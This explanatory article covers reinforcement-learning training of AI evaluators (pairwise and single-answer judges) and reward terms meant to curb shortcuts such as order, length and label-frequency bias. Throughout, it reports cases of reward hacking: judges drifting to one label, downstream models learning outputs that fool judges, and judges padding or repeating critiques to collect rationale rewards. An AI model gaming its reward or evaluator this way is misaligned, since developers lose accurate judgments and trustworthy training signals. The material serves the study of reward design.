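# Calibration, consistency and format rewards as guards against shortcuts in trained AI evaluators

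## How is an AI evaluator trained, and what shortcuts can it learn?

An AI evaluator is a language model that judges answers, usually those written by other language models. Researchers also call it a judge, a verifier or a generative reward model. Developers use evaluators because human grading is slow and many tasks have no answer key. A program can check the final number in a maths problem or run tests on code, but it cannot grade an essay in the same way. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lists proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers among the cases without an exact checker, where developers rely on rewards from a trained model instead.

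Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *J1* that evaluators are used at every stage of a model's development. They supply rewards during training, check candidate answers once a model is in use, and score finished models on benchmarks. A biased evaluator on a benchmark ranks models in the wrong order. The same bias does more damage in training, because another model learns from it.

AI evaluators take two basic forms. A pairwise evaluator reads a question with two answers and names the better one. A single-answer (or "pointwise") evaluator reads one answer and either scores it or rules it correct or incorrect. *FairJudge* (2026) writes these as Judge(x₁, x₂) → y and Judge(x) → y. Only the pairwise form has an order of answers that could influence the verdict. Pairwise judging is also slower. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), training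 another model against a pairwise judge took roughly six times as long as against a single-answer one, because the judge had to compare every answer in a batch with every other. But people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score one. Whitehouse and colleagues avoided this problem by training a single-answer evaluator from pairwise labels. It scored the two answers separately and was rewarded if the better one got the higher score.

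### One training step

Most newer evaluators write some reasoning before giving a verdict, and developers train both the reasoning and the verdict with reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a program scores them, and training then makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares the scores of several outputs for the same prompt.

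Take one training pair with a label saying that answer A is better. The evaluator reads the pair and writes several independent judgments, each with its own reasoning and verdict. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *StepWiser*, drew four per prompt for a judge of individual steps in maths solutions. A program then extracts each verdict and compares it with the label. A match earns 1 and a mismatch 0, and this is the accuracy reward. Next comes the advantage, which says how much better a judgment did than its group. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the usual formula, where G is the number of judgments, rᵢ is the reward of judgment i, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

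Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / (std(r₁, …, r_G) + ε)

If three of four verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right verdict gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73. If only one is right, it gets about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

The update raises the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in judgments with a positive advantage, and lowers it in those with a negative one. To keep the update small, GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model wrote it, and stops rewarding further change once the ratio between the two leaves a set range. It can also penalize the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself.

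This procedure gives every token in a judgment the same credit, whether it belongs to a sharp observation or to padding. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) adds that even when a human has explained in writing why one answer is better, the accuracy reward doesn't use that explanation. And if all the verdicts in a group agree, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the evaluator learns nothing from that pair. In early experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the judge soon gave four identical verdicts on many prompts, and its performance stopped improving after about 200 steps. They responded by raising the upper limit on probability changes.

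### Why a 0/1 reward misses shortcuts

Suppose the longer answer is the better one in 70% of training pairs. An evaluator that always picks the longer answer earns an average reward of 0.7 without reading either answer. A careful evaluator that reads both answers but is right on only 70% of pairs, because the pairs are hard, earns the same average reward, so the reward does not favor it over the length rule. Even a flawless evaluator gets the same reward as the length rule on 70% of pairs, so only the other 30% provide evidence against the rule.

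Training could teach an evaluator to pick the longer answer. An evaluator with no skill yet might do so in two of its four judgments of each pair. The mean reward is then 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for the right verdicts and −1 for the wrong ones. The longer answer is right on 70% of pairs, so the update favours "longer" on those and "shorter" on the other 30%. A judgment that picks the longer answer therefore has an average advantage of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Careful judgments could have a higher average advantage, but GRPO can reinforce them only if the model already produces them often enough.

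Once the evaluator picks the longer answer in every sample, the rewards in each group are either all ones or all zeros. Both cases give zero advantages, so the accuracy reward can no longer correct the evaluator on the 30% of pairs it gets wrong.

Real evaluators are rarely this extreme, but unanimous groups are common. Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, trained a pairwise judge for several Indian languages and found that all samples chose the same side in 78% of groups. Many of those groups were presumably right, but within each one every sample received the same accuracy reward, so that reward could not favor one sample over another.

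### The main shortcuts

Favoring an answer for its position is the easiest shortcut to measure, because swapping two answers doesn't change their quality. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents Rubric-ARM, an evaluator in which one model writes a list of criteria for a question and a second model judges two answers against it. The paper tests Rubric-ARM and four other evaluators on six benchmarks, with the answers in the dataset's original order, with every pair flipped, and with a random order for each pair.

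The largest change came from RRM-7B, an earlier evaluator that reasons before giving its verdict. On PPE-IFEval, a set of comparisons about following explicit instructions, it scored 29.6% in one order and 75.8% in the other, a change of 46.2 points on the same questions and answers. With the orders mixed, it scored 51.0%, about chance. The table gives the percentage-point gap between each evaluator's best and worst conditions.

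| Evaluator | PPE-IFEval | IFBench | InfoBench | Average over six benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RRM-7B | 46.2 | 44.0 | 11.9 | 22.08 |
| RM-R1-7B (DeepSeek version) | 3.7 | 7.4 | 9.9 | 6.15 |
| RM-R1-7B (Qwen version) | 4.8 | 1.4 | 11.9 | 4.58 |
| Rubric-RM | 3.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.47 |
| Rubric-ARM | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.27 |

Order-consistent accuracy is the share of pairs a model judges correctly in both orders. On PPE-IFEval, RRM-7B's order-consistent accuracy can be at most 29.6%, its score in the worse order. Accuracy measured in only one order can therefore be badly misleading.

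The gap can miss order bias (a verdict that depends on which answer comes first), though. If a dataset puts the better answer first half the time, an evaluator that always picks the first answer scores 50% before and after the flip, so the gap is zero. A small gap is therefore only weak evidence that order bias is absent. Rubric-ARM's low figures on PPE-IFEval and IFBench are more convincing than the rest, because RRM-7B's swings on those two sets show that their original ordering exposes the bias.

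Xu and colleagues credit part of this stability to shuffling the answers during training, which breaks the link between position and label. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of shuffling. Rubric-RM, a predecessor trained by imitating examples, without reinforcement learning, already averages 2.47, so the written criteria may account for some of the gain. Whitehouse and colleagues take another approach, rewarding their evaluator for being right in both orders.

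Length is harder to identify as a shortcut, since longer answers are often better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tried to separate length from quality, using general-purpose models as judges. Some pairs set a complete answer against the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, so the longer one was better. Others tested whether judges favoured an expanded answer for its length alone. All four judges picked the complete answer in at least 88% of the cut pairs, although there were only 25 of these. Three of them still favoured the expanded answers in the other test, scoring between +0.24 and +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference, while Claude scored −0.12.

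Length can bias a reward model in either direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five scalar reward models, which output a number without any written reasoning. The study lengthened correct solutions to school maths problems from about 171 words to about 477. An older model scored the longer versions higher. Developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, which left these models with the opposite bias. They scored the longer versions lower, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

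The same reward models also scored answers partly by style, including how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. When a correct answer opened with an expression of uncertainty, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) changed only the labels attached to answers, such as the source, the date, or the author's education, age, gender or ethnicity. It describes judges that rely on such cues without mentioning them in their justifications.

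Generic praise is a shortcut in an evaluator's reasons rather than in its verdict. The evaluator can call any answer clear, accurate and well organised, whatever it contains, and pick the winner using some other cue. Accuracy training rewards only the verdict, so it neither discourages this nor encourages reasons drawn from the evidence. A right verdict is also weak evidence of sound reasons. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had a small model write critiques of maths solutions with the reference solution in view, and kept only those that ended in the right verdict. Human readers checked small samples of 30 and found the content accurate in only 77% to 80% of cases.

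The last shortcut is to guess the more common label, which requires no cue in the answers. Under one labelling method that Xiong and colleagues used, 70.2% of the solution steps were labelled "correct", so a judge that always answered "correct" would score 0.702. They removed surplus examples until the two labels were equally common, then tested what happened without this balancing. That test used a different labelling method, under which only 56.5% of the labels were "correct". Even so, their 7-billion-parameter judge's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, fell from 60.5 to 47.9. ProcessBench takes the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions, so a judge that calls everything correct scores zero. The small imbalance did serious harm, probably because each round of training strengthened the bias left by the previous one.

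### Two kinds of exploitation

An evaluator that guesses the more common label is exploiting its training reward, because the reward goes up without the judging getting any better. Yang and colleagues saw the opposite of the StepWiser result in a verifier that labels whole maths solutions true or false. About 75% of the solutions in its training data were incorrect, and the verifier quickly drifted towards answering "False" to everything. Sampling equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions solved the problem.

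A separate problem arises once the evaluator is trained and its verdicts become the reward for a downstream model. The downstream model learns to produce whatever the evaluator accepts, while the evaluator stays fixed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, a model trained this way did very well on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark also judged by a model, by learning a style of output that fools judges. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers, conclude that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while wrong approvals that the downstream model can learn to trigger may stall or ruin it.

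Shortcuts connect the two problems, since an evaluator that has learned to favor long answers will train a downstream model to write them. But fixing one problem may not fix the other. Balanced labels stopped Yang and colleagues' verifier from answering "False" every time, but they would not stop it from approving some strange string of characters that never appeared in its training data. A downstream model that samples many thousands of answers may well come across such a string. A more accurate evaluator is not necessarily harder to exploit, either. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) trained a small model against several judges, and of two closely related ones, the model exploited the more accurate one more often (accuracy of 0.979 against 0.933).

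### Adding terms to the reward

Shuffling and balancing work on the data. Developers can also change the reward itself by adding auxiliary terms to accuracy. A consistency term pays for verdicts that stay the same, and stay right, when the answers change places. A rationale term pays for reasons that match those of human experts or that point to evidence in the answers. A calibration term pays for stated confidence that matches the frequency of being right, so that verdicts given at 80% are right about 80% of the time. A format term pays for a prescribed layout, for instance a separate explanation under each criterion and a verdict that a program can read. In general form, with a weight w for each of K terms:

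R = R_accuracy + w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_K R_K

These terms act loosely as regularisers. In statistics, a regulariser is an addition to the training objective that favours some solutions over others that fit the data about equally well. The length rule and the careful evaluator are both 70% accurate, so accuracy alone cannot separate them. An auxiliary term can, but only if they differ on what it measures. The length rule would pass several of these tests. It picks the same answer in either order, is perfectly calibrated on the training pairs if it states 70% confidence every time, and can fill in any template. Of the four terms, only the one that scores reasons has much chance of catching it, and only if that term can distinguish a reason drawn from the answers from a stock phrase.

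The terms also differ from regularisers because they are themselves rewards, which a model can learn to collect. Discouraging a model from relying on one cue can also make it rely more on another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) showed this in a model trained to answer questions, not to evaluate answers. Subtracting a length penalty from the model's reward shortened its responses as intended, but also made it overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

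The reward formula ranges from simple to elaborate. Xu and colleagues add only a format reward to accuracy. Raj and colleagues give their judge +4 for ranking the two answers correctly, −0.5 if the separate scores it gives them contradict that ranking, and −8 if a program cannot read the verdict. They also subtract an amount that grows with the distance between the judge's scores and the reference scores. They call this last term calibration, though it concerns the accuracy of scores, not stated confidence. In 78% of groups, every sample picks the same side, so either all of them earn the +4 or none do, and it cancels out of the advantage. Anything the judge learns from those pairs therefore comes from the other terms.

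The weights can apply to advantages instead of rewards. *JudgePanel* (2026) computes a separate advantage for each reward, scaled by that reward's spread within the group, and then adds the advantages using fixed weights.

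## Does rewarding the same verdict in both orders remove order bias?

Shuffling the answers in training stops a pairwise judge from gaining by favoring the first one, but doesn't penalize it for using position to break ties. When the judge can't decide, picking the first answer is right half the time, the same as a random choice. Showing every pair in both orders as separate training examples doesn't change this, because the first answer is right in exactly one of the two. A consistency term removes position as a tie-breaker by scoring the two verdicts together.

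### The both-orders rule

Whitehouse and colleagues built such a term into J1, their family of evaluators, which they trained with GRPO on about 22,000 synthetic pairs. To make a pair from an open-ended question, a language model alters the question slightly and answers the altered version. That answer may be good in itself, but it is the worse of the two because it answers the wrong question.

Each pair appears twice in the training batch, once in each order. The judge gets the reward only if its verdict is right both times.

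The effect is easy to work out. Let p be the chance of a right verdict when the better answer comes first, and q the chance when it comes second. If the two verdicts are independent, the average rewards are:

Accuracy: (p + q) / 2 = m

Both orders: p × q = m² − (d/2)²

Here m is the average of p and q, and d is the gap between them. The accuracy reward depends only on m, while the both-orders rule also subtracts an amount that grows with d. A judge with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 earns 0.60 under the accuracy reward and 0.27 under the both-orders rule, while a judge with 0.6 in each order earns 0.60 and 0.36. The both-orders rule also rewards improvement more in the weaker order. For the first judge, raising q by 0.1 adds 0.09 to the both-orders reward, and raising p by 0.1 adds only 0.03.

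Rewarding the same verdict in both orders can correct a strong order bias only if some of the sampled verdicts go against that bias. A judge that always picks the first answer earns zero on every judgment, and when all the rewards in a group are equal, GRPO learns nothing from the pair.

The other weakness is that when a judge cannot tell which answer is better, the rule rewards it for replacing position with some arbitrary feature of the answers themselves, such as length. On these pairs, picking the first answer now earns 0, and tossing a separate coin in each order earns 0.25. But always picking the longer answer earns about 0.5, because the choice stays the same when the order is swapped and is right on about half the pairs.

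### What the rule changed in J1

The controlled comparison trained three judges from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The first trained on each pair in a single random order, the second on both orders as separate examples, and the third with the consistency reward. The table gives results, in percentages, on PPE Correctness, a large set of comparisons where one answer is objectively right, and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 hard pairs. "Flips" are pairs where swapping the answers changed the verdict.

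| Measure | No training | Single random order | Both orders | Consistency reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPE: right in the first order | 54.7 | 58.3 | 59.2 | 58.4 |
| PPE: right in the swapped order | 54.1 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 58.2 |
| PPE: right in both orders | 30.2 | 38.3 | 39.1 | 43.9 |
| PPE: flips | 44.1 | 36.7 | 36.8 | 28.7 |
| JudgeBench: right in the first order | 67.4 | 48.3 | 63.1 | 52.3 |
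| JudgeBench: right in the swapped order | 42.3 | 59.4 | 51.4 | 64.6 |
| JudgeBench: right in both orders | 32.3 | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.4 |
| JudgeBench: flips | 37.4 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 26.0 |

On PPE, training on both orders barely changed the flip rate compared with training on a single random order. The consistency reward cut the flip rate from 36.8% to 28.7% and raised order-consistent accuracy from 39.1% to 43.9%. Accuracy in the first order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%, so the judge became more consistent but no better at picking the right answer.

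The judge got the remaining pairs wrong in both orders. Their share, found by subtracting the other two figures from 100, rose from 24.1% to 27.4%. Flips fell by 8.1 points, of which about 4.8 became right in both orders and 3.3 became wrong in both. That split, roughly 59 to 41, is very close to the judge's ordinary accuracy, as one would expect if the reward mostly made the judge give the same answer in both orders on pairs where its verdict had depended on the order.

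The JudgeBench results are weaker. Order-consistent accuracy rose from 42.0% to 45.4%, a gain of about 12 pairs. The consistency reward did not remove order bias on these harder pairs. The judge trained with it scored 52.3% in one order and 64.6% in the other, a gap of 12.3 points, while the judge trained on both orders had a gap of 11.7 points in the opposite direction. The judge trained on a single random order did better in the same order as the judge with the consistency reward, so the direction of the bias may vary between training runs.

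Telling a judge to ignore order isn't enough to remove order bias. J1's prompt includes that instruction, but the two judges trained without the consistency reward still changed their verdicts on more than a third of PPE pairs when the responses were swapped.

Some flips come from random noise rather than order bias. A judge that tosses a fair coin for each verdict prefers neither position, yet it flips on half of all pairs. When J1 judges scored each pair several times and averaged the scores, order-consistent accuracy rose at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. Averaging reduces noise but not a steady preference for one position, so noise caused at least part of the inconsistency. The consistency reward penalizes both noise and order bias, so a lower flip rate doesn't show which of them fell.

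### Removing the order altogether

A judge that scores one answer at a time can't be influenced by their order, but it can give both answers the same score. Whitehouse and colleagues (ICLR 2026) reported results for single-answer and pairwise judges with 32 billion parameters. On PPE Correctness, the single-answer judge was right on 69.3% of pairs and tied on 13.0%. The pairwise judge was right in both orders on 65.2% of pairs and flipped its verdict or tied on 14.5%.

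The two judges seem about equally accurate, despite the single-answer judge's apparent win. The pairwise judge was right on about 74% of pairs in any one order. The single-answer judge's 69.3% counts every tie as a failure, and would rise to about 75.8% if a coin toss settled the ties. The judges differ mainly in how they fail on pairs they cannot separate. The single-answer judge returns a tie, which a developer can see and handle. The pairwise judge returns an ordinary-looking verdict that depends on the order, which a developer won't notice without running the pair twice.

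Training one model to both score single answers and compare pairs did slightly better than training separate models. When it scored answers one at a time, this model was right on 70.6% of pairs and tied on 10.5%. When it compared two answers directly, it was right in both orders on 67.0% of pairs, but it flipped its verdict or tied on 17.0%, compared with 14.5% for the model trained only on pairs.

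Neither format does anything about cues inside the answers. A single-answer judge can prefer length just as easily as a pairwise one.

### A length rule passes the test

Four hypothetical judges compare a large set of answer pairs in which the better answer comes first half the time. One always picks the answer shown first. Another reads the content and is right 80% of the time in each order, with its errors in one order independent of its errors in the other. The third picks the longer answer, which is better in 70% of pairs, and the fourth picks the shorter answer.

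| Judge | Accuracy reward | Right in both orders | Same verdict in both orders, right or wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always first | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Reads the content | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Longer answer | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Shorter answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The both-orders rule eliminates the always-first judge, as intended. But it also ranks the length rule above the judge that reads the content, although the accuracy reward correctly ranked the content judge higher. The length rule loses nothing when the answers are swapped because the same answer is longer in either order. The content judge loses 0.16 because it errs on different pairs in the two orders.

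A consistency term removes only shortcuts whose verdict changes under the transformation it tests. Swapping two answers doesn't change their length, formatting, confident tone or resemblance to a particular model's style, so an evaluator can rely on these features and still give the same verdict in both orders. The term can therefore favor that evaluator over one that judges the answers on their merits, but noisily.

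The example treats the content judge's two verdicts as independent, but real judges tend to make their mistakes on the hard pairs, so they are right in both orders more often than the example assumes. If the correlation between being right in one order and being right in the other is ρ, the content judge is right in both orders at a rate of 0.64 + 0.16ρ, which exceeds the length rule's rate once ρ is above 0.375. The PPE figures for J1 imply a correlation of about 0.19 for the judge trained on both orders and about 0.41 for the one with the consistency reward. A realistic content judge could therefore do better or worse than the length rule.

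Keeping ordinary accuracy in the reward also helps. If a developer adds the both-orders reward to accuracy with a weight w, the content judge's reward is 0.80 + 0.64w and the length rule's is 0.70 + 0.70w, so the content judge's is higher as long as w is below about 1.67.

The last column of the table shows the reward when it ignores the labels and depends only on whether the verdicts in the two orders agree. Both length rules earn the maximum reward, including the one that is wrong on 70% of pairs.

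### Linking the two orders through the advantage

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, tied the orders together without paying for agreement at all. J4R (short for Judge for Reasoning) is a 7-billion-parameter pairwise judge for reasoning problems. Its reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, plus or minus 0.5 for format. The change lies in how training compares the rewards. The judge writes 32 judgments of each pair, 16 in each order, and every judgment gets two advantages, which the method adds together:

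A = (r − mean of all 32) / (std of all 32) + (r − mean of own 16) / (std of own 16)

The method is called Equivalent Initial State GRPO (EIS-GRPO) because it treats the two orders as equivalent starting points for the same task.

The shared comparison matters most for a badly biased judge. Suppose, setting format rewards aside, that the judge always picks the first answer. All 16 verdicts are right in one order and all 16 are wrong in the other. Ordinary GRPO treats each order as its own group, and the rewards within each group are identical, so there is no training signal. J1's rule gives every verdict zero reward, with the same result. In the shared group of 32, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the right verdicts get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones get −1. Training therefore encourages picking the first answer in one order and discourages it equally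 in the other. This leaves no net incentive to favor a position, so the judge has to find something in the answers that tells them apart.

Xu's team trained several versions of CompassJudger-7B to see how much the method adds. The "balanced" data put the better answer first in half the pairs, and the "duplicated" data included every pair in both orders as separate examples.

| Training | JudgeBench: right in both orders | JudgeBench: same verdict in both | ReasoningJudgeBench: right in both orders | ReasoningJudgeBench: same verdict in both |
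| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.1 | 68.9 | 37.7 | 68.6 |
| Balanced | 52.0 | 73.4 | 41.3 | 75.5 |
| Duplicated, 16 judgments per prompt | 51.1 | 76.0 | 38.8 | 71.6 |
| Duplicated, 32 judgments per prompt, twice the training time | 51.7 | 77.7 | 42.0 | 78.0 |
| Shared advantage only | 49.1 | 69.4 | 38.0 | 68.6 |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9 | 81.1 | 45.0 | 80.5 |

EIS-GRPO scored best on every measure and used no more training compute than balanced data. But the gain in consistency overstates how much the judge's accuracy improved. On JudgeBench, the share of pairs with the same verdict in both orders rose by 12.3 points. About 7.7 points came from pairs judged correctly in both orders, and 4.6 from pairs judged incorrectly in both. If each inconsistent pair counts as right in one order and wrong in the other, accuracy averaged over the two orders rose from 64.7% to 66.3%, a gain of 1.6 points.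 The same calculation gives a gain of 1.4 points on ReasoningJudgeBench, a set of 1,483 reasoning comparisons that Xu's team built.

Duplicated data did worse by this measure. With 32 judgments per prompt, the share of JudgeBench pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders was 8.9 percentage points higher, but 6.3 of those points were pairs it got wrong in both orders. Its accuracy averaged over the two orders fell to about 62.9%, below the starting model's, so a developer who checked only consistency would have mistaken this for an improvement.

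For each question in ReasoningJudgeBench, the team chose the right and wrong answers that were closest in length, so the judge's improvement on that benchmark could hardly have come from picking the longer answer. This doesn't control for style or other stable cues.

The shared advantage alone did not improve the judge, which scored 49.1% on JudgeBench before and after training. Xu, Zhou and colleagues explain this with a pair on which the judge does well in one order (twelve rewards of 1.5 and four of 1.0) and badly in the other (twelve of 0 and four of 1.0). A reward of 1.0 is the worst result in the good order and the best in the bad one, yet its shared advantage is about +0.28 in both. Adding the comparison within each order changes the advantage to about −1.45 in the good order and +2.02 in the bad one.

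I would not take this as the whole explanation, since J4R's own formula can only produce totals of 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5.

When the only comparison is between right and wrong verdicts, the shared advantage already has the correct sign. Noise probably contributes. When one order has a much higher average reward than the other, subtracting the joint average pushes up most judgments in the order with the higher average and pushes down most in the other, regardless of the quality of their reasoning.

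EIS-GRPO also needs a large group of judgments per pair. On ReasoningJudgeBench, its order-consistent accuracy was 40.9% with 16 judgments per pair, slightly below the accuracy of training on balanced data with 32. Accuracy rose to 45.0% with 32 judgments and did not improve further with 64.

Much of the inconsistency that remains after this training seems to be random. A majority vote over four judgments raised J4R's order-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench from 56.9% to 62.0%, and a vote over 30 raised it to 64.9%, about as large a gain as the training produced.

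J4R improved on reasoning but got worse on two other tests. It scored 77.8% on HHH, a test of judging helpfulness and safety, down from its starting model's 83.3%, and lost 2.3 points on long-form answers. Xu, Zhou and colleagues see this as a trade-off of specializing a judge that was already strong. A second version, trained on the same maths and logic problems but starting from a weaker general-purpose model, improved on both tests.

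In principle, EIS-GRPO works with any change that leaves the substance of a task intact, such as rewording the instructions. Order bias is much easier to treat this way than length bias, because swapping two answers never affects their quality. A developer could try to treat length bias by padding one of the answers, but the padding may well make that answer worse. Training would then penalize the judge for correctly changing its verdict.

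### Balancing preferences across a batch

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-Zero*, corrected order bias across each batch. Their pairwise judge compares pieces of creative writing, mostly in Chinese, and scores each from 0 to 10. If most verdicts in a batch favor the first answer, training reduces the advantage of correct verdicts for the first answer and increases the advantage of correct verdicts for the second. If 60 of 100 verdicts favor the first answer, training multiplies these advantages by 40/50 = 0.8 and 60/50 = 1.2, respectively.

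Training a judge to imitate order-consistent examples did not make it order-neutral. To prepare the judge for reinforcement learning, the team collected example judgments from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only the 500 of 1,000 pairs that Claude had judged correctly in both orders, and trained the judge on both versions of each. The resulting judge favored the second answer, the opposite of Claude's bias.

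Reinforcement learning on balanced pairs then brought the average preference close to 50% without weighting. Adding the weighting made the preference vary less from batch to batch.

However, picking the first answer 50% of the time is much easier than being consistent. A coin toss would do it, and so would a judge that favors the first answer on poems and the second on essays. This matters here because the judge was right on only 57.5% and 54.8% of pairs in the team's two writing tests, so it must have been close to guessing on many of them.

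Jia and colleagues also used the judge to train a downstream model. This model wrote shorter responses than one trained against a scalar reward model (a mean length of 1,292 versus 1,872) and far less text explaining how well it had met the request (58 versus 417). The two training runs also used different algorithms and different kinds of evaluator, so these improvements are not evidence for the position weighting in particular.

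### Consistency without labels

The methods so far all use labels to decide which verdicts are right. Two others reward a judge for agreeing with itself.

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human label with one built from the judge's own verdicts. The judge gives eight verdicts on a pair of answers, each scored −1 if it favors the first answer and +1 if it favors the second. The method adds their average to the average of the labels it assigned to the same pair in earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new label. If six of the eight verdicts favor the first answer, the current average is −0.5. With a past average of +0.6, the sum is +0.1 and the label is "second". Verdicts that match the label get a reward of +1, and the others get −1.

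A further 0.1 goes to matching verdicts whose written critiques are most similar to the others in the group. This measures agreement among the judge's own critiques and doesn't compare them with human experts' reasons.

Order consistency improved even though the reward never compares the two orders. With Qwen3-4B as the starting model, order-consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 50.0% to 56.1%, compared with 51.1% after ordinary reinforcement learning with human labels. On RewardBench, a broader test of preference judgments, it rose from 69.7% to 74.2%, compared with 71.4% with human labels. One plausible reason is that order easily changes the outcome when a judge's verdicts are almost evenly split, and training on agreement makes such splits rarer.

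The reward uses no human labels, but the team used them to choose the pairs. The team removed every pair on which the starting model matched the human label in all eight attempts.

Rewarding self-agreement can also reinforce order bias. A judge that always picks the first answer agrees with itself perfectly and receives the full +1 on every pair. If a judge picks the first answer in six attempts out of eight, and has done so in earlier rounds, the label becomes "first" and training pushes the judge towards eight out of eight. The memory of earlier rounds slows sudden shifts but cannot correct a bias that was there from the start. Removing the memory lowered the average score of an 8-billion-parameter judge over five benchmarks from 73.5 to 70.4.

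Accuracy also depends on which signal is used to reward consistency. When Liang and colleagues rewarded the model's confidence in its own tokens instead of critique similarity, JudgeBench accuracy dropped from 56.1% to between 50.3% and 51.2%. They attribute this to reward exploitation, in which the model learned to prefer confident but wrong tokens. Critique similarity could also be exploited, because stock phrases that fit any answer are very similar to each other.

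In *SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a single model writes the answers and judges them. It writes four answers to a prompt and compares each of the six pairs four times, swapping the order in half of the comparisons. Each answer's reward is its share of wins. A verdict earns +1 if its winner is above its loser in the overall ranking, −1 if it is below, and 0 if they are level.

Here the swap does protect against order bias. A judge that always picks the first answer gives each answer in a pair two wins, so equal numbers of its verdicts agree with and contradict the ranking, and its average reward is zero. But a judge that sorts the answers by any fixed rule, even from worst to best, earns +1 on every verdict.

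SERL has a separate safeguard against length: a win counts towards an answer's reward only if the two answers are within 20% of each other in length, and a longer winner gets less credit than a shorter one. This limits how much the writer can gain from long answers, but it does not stop the judge from using length. Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer, and the four answers it compares have 100, 105, 110 and 115 words. With the reduced credit, the longest answer collects about 2.74 wins per round of comparisons, the next 1.86, then 0.95 and 0. The ranking still runs from longest to shortest, every verdict agrees with it, and the judge gets the full reward.

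The answers themselves improved. Qwen3-8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. The starting model presumably judged well enough for its majority verdict to be a useful guide. With a weaker or more biased starting judge, the same reward would reinforce whatever stable preference it already had.

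## Does rewarding sound reasons stop right verdicts for wrong reasons?

An evaluator that always picks the longer answer gives the same verdict whichever answer comes first, so a consistency term doesn't penalize this shortcut. A rationale term might, because it scores the evaluator's explanation of its choice, which may not identify any real flaw in the shorter answer.

### How often the reasons are wrong

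In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI judges reach the right verdict for wrong reasons. They used HelpSteer3, a public set of answer pairs whose human annotators explained their preferences, and had a strong language model compare each judge's critique with the human one. For the DeepSeek version of RM-R1-7B, 44.24% of right verdicts came with a flawed critique. The figure was 26.10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33.62% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both large general-purpose models. On maths problems, models almost never reached the right answer through wrong working.

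The team explains this by the number of possible answers, since a maths problem has countless ones while a pairwise judge chooses between two. A judge that guesses is right half the time, so if all its errors came from guessing, it would make one lucky guess for every wrong verdict. RM-R1-7B is right on about 65% of HelpSteer3 pairs and wrong on the other 35%, so lucky guesses would make up 35/65, or 54%, of its right verdicts. The same calculation gives 22% for Gemini and 24% for Claude. These figures are close enough to the measured rates that guessing could account for much of the problem.

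The rates also depend heavily on who wrote the reference reasons and how strict the comparison is. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checked Gemini 2.5 Pro on pairs from the same dataset, using reference explanations that another model had compiled from the human reviews. It found wrong reasons behind only 12.4% of Gemini's right verdicts, less than half the other figure. Such percentages are useful for comparing judges under one method, but I wouldn't read any of them as the true rate.

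### A bonus for matching reasons

Wang, Wang and colleagues' remedy is a bonus on top of the accuracy reward. During training, a small language model picks out the decisive arguments in the judge's critique and in the human one, and counts the matches. It then computes an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's arguments that match) and recall (the share of the human arguments that the judge found). The reward is:

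- −1 if the output is unreadable
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right and F1 is 0.5 or less
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and F1 is above 0.5

Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the human gave two decisive arguments and the judge gives three. With one match, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the judge gets no bonus. With two matches, F1 is 0.8, so the judge gets the bonus.

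The team first based the bonus on recall alone, but the judge learned to write too many critiques, which raised its reward and lowered its benchmark scores. The team then switched to F1, which penalizes surplus arguments, but in longer training runs the judge began repeating the same critique over and over. Its outputs became very long, its score for reasons rose and its accuracy reward fell. In response, the team instructed the matching model to check for repetition first and return zero if it found any.

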